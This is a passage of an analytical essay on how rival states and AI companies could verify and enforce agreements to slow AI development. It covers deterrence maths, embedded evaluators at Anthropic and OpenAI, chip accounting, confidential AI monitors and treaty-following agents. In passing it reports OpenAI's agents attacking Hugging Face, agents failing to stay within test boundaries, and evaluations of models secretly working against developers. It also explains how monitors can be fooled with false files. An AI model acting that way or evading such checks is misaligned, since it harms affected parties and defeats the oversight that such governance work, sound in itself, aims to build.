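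McBride and Thierer's point about leadership is harder to answer. A country that is ahead gives up more by stopping than its rival does. Daley accepts that a leader who expected a lasting advantage would have little reason to join even a system of warnings. Scher and colleagues reply that winning is worthless if the winner loses control of what it builds. They cite many experts' estimates of around a 10% chance of human extinction and call that risk unacceptable, but their reply will persuade only governments that believe those estimates.

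### What the two governments want

The Trump administration does not seem to believe it, but its position has moved. Its July 2025 plan called AI a race for "global dominance" and promised to remove regulation. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes how Trump ordered officials in June 2026 to set up a system in which companies voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government review before release. In November he agreed to the joint guardrails but said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. A short deal with China might fit that position, but a new world agency would not.

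China is friendlier to cooperation in its public statements. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to jointly guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But Tom's Hardware reports that China is wary of a joint slowdown because it suspects the United States could use one to hold back Chinese developers. The suspicion is reasonable, since a freeze would preserve the American lead.

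The United States restricts sales of its best chips to China, and on 16 November it also limited remote access to some of them. China objected. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the Americans kept chip controls out of the September talks. Chips are probably what China wants most from an AI agreement, so leaving them out made the hotline easier to agree on but gave China little reason to accept a limit on training. Under the draft treaties from MIRI's researchers, only member countries could have large numbers of AI chips. This would give China a reason to join, but it would also give the United States a reason to hesitate.

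Other countries could start negotiating a treaty without the rival powers. In 2007, a group of states frustrated by vetoes began negotiating a ban on cluster bombs, with a two-year deadline and majority voting. The resulting treaty has 111 signatories, according to Wan, Tefera and colleagues. The United States, Russia and China did not join, and Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster bombs since, but the researchers think the ban has damaged the reputation of countries that use them.

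Reputation alone would have little effect on AI, because almost all the leading developers are American or Chinese. Access to markets could have more effect. Scholefield and colleagues cite research by Hoffman and others which found that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include ways to enforce them. Under one proposal in their review, member states would refuse to trade AI products with countries that fail to meet common safety standards. If the group included the European Union, losing that trade could be costly for American companies, whether or not their government had signed a treaty.

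## Measures that would help both treaties and company agreements

Researchers have proposed several tools to help rival states reach treaties on AI and keep them. Most would make it easier to notice cheating, find a bargain or apply penalties quickly. Companies need help with all three, and how much they need depends on how tempting it is to cheat.

### How likely a cheat must be to get caught

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, two companies get 3 points each per period if both are careful and 1 each if both race, while a company that cheats on a careful rival gets 5. Suppose the rival ends the agreement for good as soon as it catches the cheat. Let *q* be the chance of catching a cheat in each period, and let *d* be the value today of a point that arrives next period. A patient company might have a *d* of 0.9, while a company that expects the race to be over soon has a lower *d*.

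Cheating for one period gains 5 − 3 = 2 points immediately. If the rival notices, the cheat gets 1 instead of 3 in every later period. Losing 2 points each time costs 2*d* + 2*d*² + 2*d*³ and so on in today's points, which adds up to 2*d*/(1 − *d*). The cheat pays this cost only with probability *q*, so keeping the agreement pays if *q* × 2*d*/(1 − *d*) is at least 2. With the payoffs left visible, the condition becomes:

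*q* ≥ (1 − *d*)(5 − 3) / (*d*(3 − 1))

A company that cheats without being caught faces the same choice again in the next period, so if cheating once isn't in its interest, cheating until it is caught isn't either.

| Situation | Calculation | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Patient company, *d* = 0.9 | (0.1 × 2) / (0.9 × 2) | 0.11 |
| Impatient company, *d* = 0.6 | (0.4 × 2) / (0.6 × 2) | 0.67 |
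| Patient company, but cheating pays 15 instead of 5 | (0.1 × 12) / (0.9 × 2) | 0.67 |
| Impatient company that also pays a fine of 5 in the period after it cheats, if caught | 2 / (3 + 3) | 0.33 |

In the last row, a cheat who is caught loses 3 points in today's terms from the end of the agreement and another 0.6 × 5 = 3 from the fine. The fine therefore doubles the loss from getting caught, which halves the chance of detection that the agreement needs. If *d* is below 0.5 and there is no fine, even certain detection is not enough to deter cheating.

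Rapid progress in AI makes both numbers worse. If AI speeds up its own development, a secret head start may be worth far more than 5. A company that expects the race to end within a year or two will also care less about later periods.

Frequent checks make cheating easier to deter. A company that values the next quarter at 0.9 times the current one values next year at about 0.66 times this year. To deter such a company, an inspector who came once a year would need a 52% chance of catching it, because it could benefit from a whole year of cheating before the inspection. An inspector who came every quarter would need only an 11% chance each time, or about 38% over the year.

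Several weak checks can also add up to a stronger one. Three methods that each catch a cheat 31% of the time will together catch it 67% of the time, if they fail independently. If all three rely on the company's own records, one set of forged records could defeat them all.

### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators can check continually because they work inside the company. Amodei wants them to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains its models and the finished models. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. This is the furthest along of the measures here, because two companies agreed terms with evaluators in the autumn of 2026.

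Anthropic has given outside evaluators the widest access. It announced on 15 October 2026 that a team from METR had started work (*An update on independent evaluators*). Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR may dispute these redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

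Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

A separate METR project shows how much a company may want to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said the details could have shown other developers how to go faster.

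That outcome is less of a problem for an agreement to slow down than it sounds, because a rival wants to know how fast Anthropic is moving and doesn't need to know how Anthropic does it. METR was free to publish its overall conclusion. The rival would still need to trust METR's judgement, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where they are relying on its word.

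OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but on 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, each with its own limited task. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the tasks, and Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms.

| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | Terms |
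|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success | METR sets its own priorities within that run; the scope of a second assessment is still open |
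| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, without payment; no published results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish important information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such assessments yet, that evaluators can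 ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often gets to approve the individual evaluators as well. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the evaluators' own announcements support this claim. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

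Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most serious gap for an agreement between companies. If OpenAI promised Anthropic that it would pause and then didn't, an evaluator studying the quality of alignment tests might never see the evidence, so *q* would hardly rise.

Transluce negotiated two terms that other evaluators should copy. It will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so a rival can draw its own conclusions from a refusal. It will also give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee can compare them with the public version.

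Companies also worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that one proposal would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This is reasonable for individuals but would be a mistake for whole organisations, because a body that sees several companies can judge them all by the same standard. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise. Apart from exceptions the report identifies, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. An organisation could put a separate team in each company and have all the teams answer the same questions.

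How evaluators are paid is another weak point. METR relies on donations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and expects each of them to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. If every company paid into one fund, no evaluator would lose income by criticising one of them.

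Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, values outside evaluators but thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is ahead of what the science can support, because companies don't yet make standard claims about safety that anyone could prove true or false. An evaluator could confirm that a company started no large training run in March, but nobody has a settled method for confirming that a model would never try to escape human control. Evaluators will therefore be more useful for an agreement about what companies do than for one about how safe their models are.

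Evaluators could help states in the same way, but a treaty would need different ones. China would not accept an American non-profit's assurance that OpenAI had stopped training, so the treaty would need teams that both governments trusted, and each government would suspect the other's members of spying. The companies' experience would still save time, because negotiators could start from tested terms on access, staff interviews and redactions.

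### Counting chips and training runs

An agreement to limit training also needs a way to detect undeclared training runs by companies or countries. The size of a run depends on the number of chips, their speed, how fully they are used and how long they run. An Nvidia H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, it performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, would take about 29,000 of these chips 100 days.

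An auditor can count the chips that a company owns or rents, calculate how much computing they could have done, and compare that with the work the company declares. Suppose a company has a million H100s and can account for 97% of their time. The missing 3% is equivalent to 30,000 chips running full time, enough to finish a secret run of 10²⁶ operations in a little over three months. The largest companies would therefore need the most exact accounts.

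The auditor must also check that the declared work is real. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of a model during training. An auditor would then repeat a short stretch of the training between two snapshots and check whether the result matches the second one. The auditor only has to repeat a random sample of these stretches. If 5% of them are false, checking 60 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

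Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concluded that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology. Rules on AI in data centres could become checkable within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Under one scheme, states would install simple verification devices in data centres and build a separate data centre, inspected and trusted by both sides, to run checks without revealing the underlying data. The finding is more convincing because Harack and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions. They were much less hopeful about checking mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. No AI agreement that states or companies have reached requires this hardware.

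Companies could start sooner than states, because they don't have to guard against a government that can put all its resources into forging evidence. An evaluator could compare records from the software that assigns work to chips with electricity bills and invoices from cloud providers. A manager who faked all three would need help from several employees and might face prosecution for fraud. The obstacle is secrecy. Anthropic gives "compute or training information" as an example of what it can't share publicly, so the evaluator would have to see the numbers and tell rivals only whether the company had stayed under the limit.

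Counting chips would not prevent the misuse of a model that already exists. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone starting a new training run.

### A monitor that keeps secrets

An AI could also serve as the evaluator that sees everything and reports only a yes or no. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes how this could work. Two organisations agree on an AI auditor and a list of questions. The auditor reads one organisation's files and asks for anything that seems to be missing. It then sends both sides its answers and an estimate of how reliable the data is, and its operator deletes the files.

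Such a monitor would ease the trade-off between transparency and security that makes arms control so difficult. But the questions need as much care as the machine, because repeated questions can reveal secrets. The answer to "Did any training run exceed 10²⁶ operations?" reveals very little. If the rival may keep asking with different numbers, however, ten yes-or-no answers can identify one size from 1,024 possibilities. The parties should therefore fix the questions before monitoring begins.

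False alarms would also do damage. Let *f* be the chance of an alarm in a period when everyone is honest, and suppose any alarm ends the agreement. With the original payoffs, the required chance of detection rises from (1 − *d*)/*d* to (1 − *d*)/*d* + 2*f*. For a patient company with *d* = 0.9, a 5% false alarm rate raises it from 11% to 21%. Worse, two honest companies would lose their agreement after 20 periods on average. An alarm should therefore lead to a visit from human inspectors before anyone retaliates.

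Forethought lists its six proposed technologies roughly from most to least achievable, and puts confidential monitoring last. An outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in the summer of 2026, supports that caution. The three researchers had six days at OpenAI and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' results were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as quoted in Mother Jones. Models have improved since, but a monitor whose findings could end an agreement would need to be far more reliable than those agents were.

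A company could also feed the monitor false files. Forethought suggests building prototypes to distinguish a real set of records from a counterfeit one. Choosing who supplies the monitor is also difficult, because some of the best models belong to the companies under inspection. OpenAI, for example, would be unlikely to let Anthropic's Claude read its training records. A data centre that both sides had inspected, like the one Harack and colleagues propose for states, would let rival companies check which model was running and whether it could send anything out.

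### Help with reaching a deal

Two companies sometimes fail to reach an agreement even though both would accept the same terms. Suppose company A would wait up to 60 days before using a new model for research, and company B would sign only if the wait was at least 45 days. A offers 30 days and B demands 75, each to leave room for bargaining, and the talks fail. In Forethought's design, each side has an AI delegate, and a neutral AI mediator receives both limits in confidence. The mediator could propose 52 days without revealing either limit.

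Each side would still have some reason to lie. If A told the mediator that its limit was 50 days and B claimed to need 55, the mediator would find no deal. Forethought acknowledges that no design can both remove this temptation completely and find most of the good bargains, though a good design could make lying less useful.

A mediator could also help with promises that depend on who else joins. Suppose companies A, B and C would each pause if any two others did, while company D insists that a Chinese developer take part. A mediator that knew all four conditions could tell A, B and C that they can pause without D. If the companies had to announce their conditions publicly, each might wait for the others to speak first.

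People can already try these tools on small matters. Forethought cites the Habermas Machine, a 2024 system that helps groups find statements they can agree on. It also warns that the security needed for high-stakes talks doesn't exist yet, and that nobody knows how to make an AI delegate reliably serve its client's deeper interests instead of pleasing the client in the short term. It expects diplomats to adopt such tools more slowly than businesses, so companies may have to solve these problems first.

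A commission for resolving disputes is a much older method and needs no AI. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the one that the START I nuclear treaty created. Diplomats, officers and technical experts from both sides met in private several times a year and decided by consensus. According to the paper, the two sides resolved disputes over START I through this commission and other diplomatic channels. AI companies could create a similar commission for the price of meeting rooms and lawyers. A Google engineer could then ask about an odd pattern in Meta's chip accounts without accusing Meta of cheating.

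### Faster rulings

When the parties can't agree on whether someone cheated, a slow ruling weakens the penalty. For the impatient company with *d* = 0.6 and a fine of 5, the agreement needs a 33% chance of detection if the fine arrives one period after the breach. If litigation delays the fine until the fourth period, the fine is worth only about 0.65 points in today's terms, and the agreement needs a 55% chance of detection.

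Forethought proposes using AI arbitrators to settle disputes faster. Before signing, the parties would confirm that the system interpreted their contract correctly. In a dispute, it would collect records, question each side, explain its decision and release any money held in escrow. The loser could pay a small fee for a more thorough review, or a larger one for human reviewers, and could eventually go to court.

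Current models can do basic versions of most of these steps, but they don't yet handle conflicting evidence about real-world events well enough, and nobody can prove they are neutral. One sensible test would be to run an AI arbitrator alongside an ordinary arbitration, with only the human ruling binding, and compare the two rulings.

This measure would help companies more than states. A court can force a company to comply with a commercial arbitration award, as long as the agreement behind it is legal, but governments rarely let any outsider, human or machine, make binding rulings about their security.

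### AI agents that obey the agreement

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes AI agents that would follow their government's instructions except where doing so would violate a particular treaty. The idea extends existing practice, since developers already train models to follow written principles, and Scale AI has marketed a military model as trained on material that includes the laws of war. If such agents worked, each government would have less need to monitor how the other used them. The agents would also be less likely to look for loopholes on their government's behalf.

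The article covers only agents that states deploy and leaves private companies for later, but the idea might be more useful to AI companies than to states. Their agents already do a growing share of research, so an agent that refused to set up a forbidden training run would hinder a breach from the start. A manager could still order the run, but would have to find people to do the work by hand, who might disclose it.

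A company that can train an agent to refuse can also train a copy that won't. Its rival would need proof that only the obedient version was running, so the problem of detection would remain. The agents would also have to interpret the agreement. The article suggests that they apply the Vienna Convention's rules on interpreting treaties, or that states write special rules and appoint a body to settle doubts. Above all, the incidents of 2026 showed that companies cannot yet make their agents stay within the boundaries of a test, so for some time a treaty should not depend on the agents' obedience.

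### What companies cannot borrow from states

Treaty inspectors can have rights that no evaluator has. A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention can't refuse a challenge inspection. The evaluator Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Governments can also compel witnesses, seize records and use spies and satellites, most of which would be crimes if one company did them to another. Companies have a partial substitute because their researchers often move to rivals, and it is hard to hide a large training run from hundreds of employees who may work for a competitor next year.

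Sanctions don't carry over to company agreements either. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear work, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency then found violations. The agency cannot punish anyone, so it reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted limits and close inspection in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left that deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, after which Iran gradually stopped complying, as Wasil and colleagues recount. Companies have no equivalent of the Security Council. They could agree on fines and deposits among themselves, but a member could refuse to pay and leave the agreement.

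Companies have the least power over firms that never join their agreement. A state can restrict a non-member's imports or its supply of chips. If the leading AI companies persuaded chipmakers and cloud providers to cut off a reckless rival, the rival could sue them for organising a boycott. They could legally offer some rewards for joining instead. The nuclear agency and the chemical weapons inspectorate help their members with peaceful uses of the technology, and an AI industry body could offer members shared testing tools or cheaper insurance. It should still share urgent security warnings with non-members, since an attack on a careless company can hurt everyone else.

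Decision-making by consensus is one state practice that AI companies would do better not to copy. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which countries coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use technology, makes decisions this way, and Russia's critics accuse it of blocking updates to the control lists. If AI companies set safety standards by consensus, the least careful member would have the same veto.

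### Tools that would also serve a cartel

The detection formula also applies to a price-fixing cartel, which has much the same structure as a pause. Anything that makes cheating on a pause easier to catch could therefore make a cartel more stable. Forethought warns that AI companies could use coordination tools to collude against the rest of society, and it admits that it is still unclear whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

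| Measure | Readiness in late 2026 | Who would gain more | How a cartel could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Under way at Anthropic and agreed at OpenAI | Companies, which can admit them without a treaty | To pass business plans between rivals |
| Chip accounting | Evaluators could start now; special hardware is years away | States, which need a check that doesn't rely on trust | To see whether a rival is about to expand |
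| Confidential monitoring | A proposal | States, whose secrets are more dangerous to reveal | To prove that nobody has cut prices |
| AI mediation | Small matters only | Either | To find a price without holding a meeting |
| Fast arbitration | Basic versions | Companies, because courts can enforce awards | To punish a member that undercuts the others |
| Agents that obey an agreement | A proposal | Either | To refuse to sell below the agreed price |

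States can also make deals at other countries' expense, but they don't have customers to overcharge or an antitrust regulator to fear. For companies, the most useful tools are also the most likely to look like collusion. A mediator that hears every company's private limits looks much like the organiser of a conspiracy, even if the companies discuss only safety.

Secrecy makes these tools dangerous, so the best safeguard is to publish the rules and keep only the companies' data secret. The companies could publish the questions a monitor may answer, exclude questions about prices and customers, and let antitrust officials read the mediator's full records. Embedded evaluators who publish their findings are the safest choice, because customers and regulators learn what rivals learn.

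### A trial ground for treaties, or a substitute for them?

Amodei's three-step plan begins with embedded evaluators, which he calls the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. If he is right, people can use company agreements to develop and test methods that a treaty will later need.

Arms control has an encouraging precedent. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place American seismometers near the main Soviet nuclear test site. Two years later the governments measured explosions at each other's sites, and in 1990 they brought into force a treaty they had signed in 1974 to limit underground tests. The private project showed that Soviet officials would accept American instruments on their territory, which many people had doubted. The governments might have succeeded without it, since relations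 were already improving.

Skills can also pass from one agreement to the next. The United States created an agency in 1988 to carry out inspections under the INF Treaty, and the same agency later handled inspections under START. A treaty body could hire people who have spent a year inside Anthropic, because they will know where a company keeps its training records and how it might hide a training run.

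The rival view is that voluntary measures relieve the pressure for a treaty. According to NDTV, AI companies are pitching outside evaluators as a way to advance the technology safely without slowing it down. A government that wants to avoid a difficult negotiation could cite those evaluators as proof that someone is already overseeing the companies. Nuclear testing provides a precedent for this fear too. After the 1963 ban ended most of the fallout that had alarmed the public, governments took until 1996 to complete a treaty that also banned underground tests.

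On the evidence so far, the argument that company agreements can serve as a trial ground for treaties is convincing for verification but weak for restraint. Anthropic and OpenAI are gaining experience with access, redaction and disputes that treaty negotiators could use. Neither has tested a joint pause, so negotiators of a treaty to slow AI development would have no company experience to draw on when deciding what should trigger a pause, how to penalize violations or how to restart.

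Whether the pressure for a treaty fades depends partly on what the companies ask of governments. Amodei has called on governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, which would make the experiment a legal requirement. A company that cited its own evaluators as a reason to reject such a law would be using them as a substitute for it. The terms on which companies give evaluators access will be another clue. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow their six-week pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.
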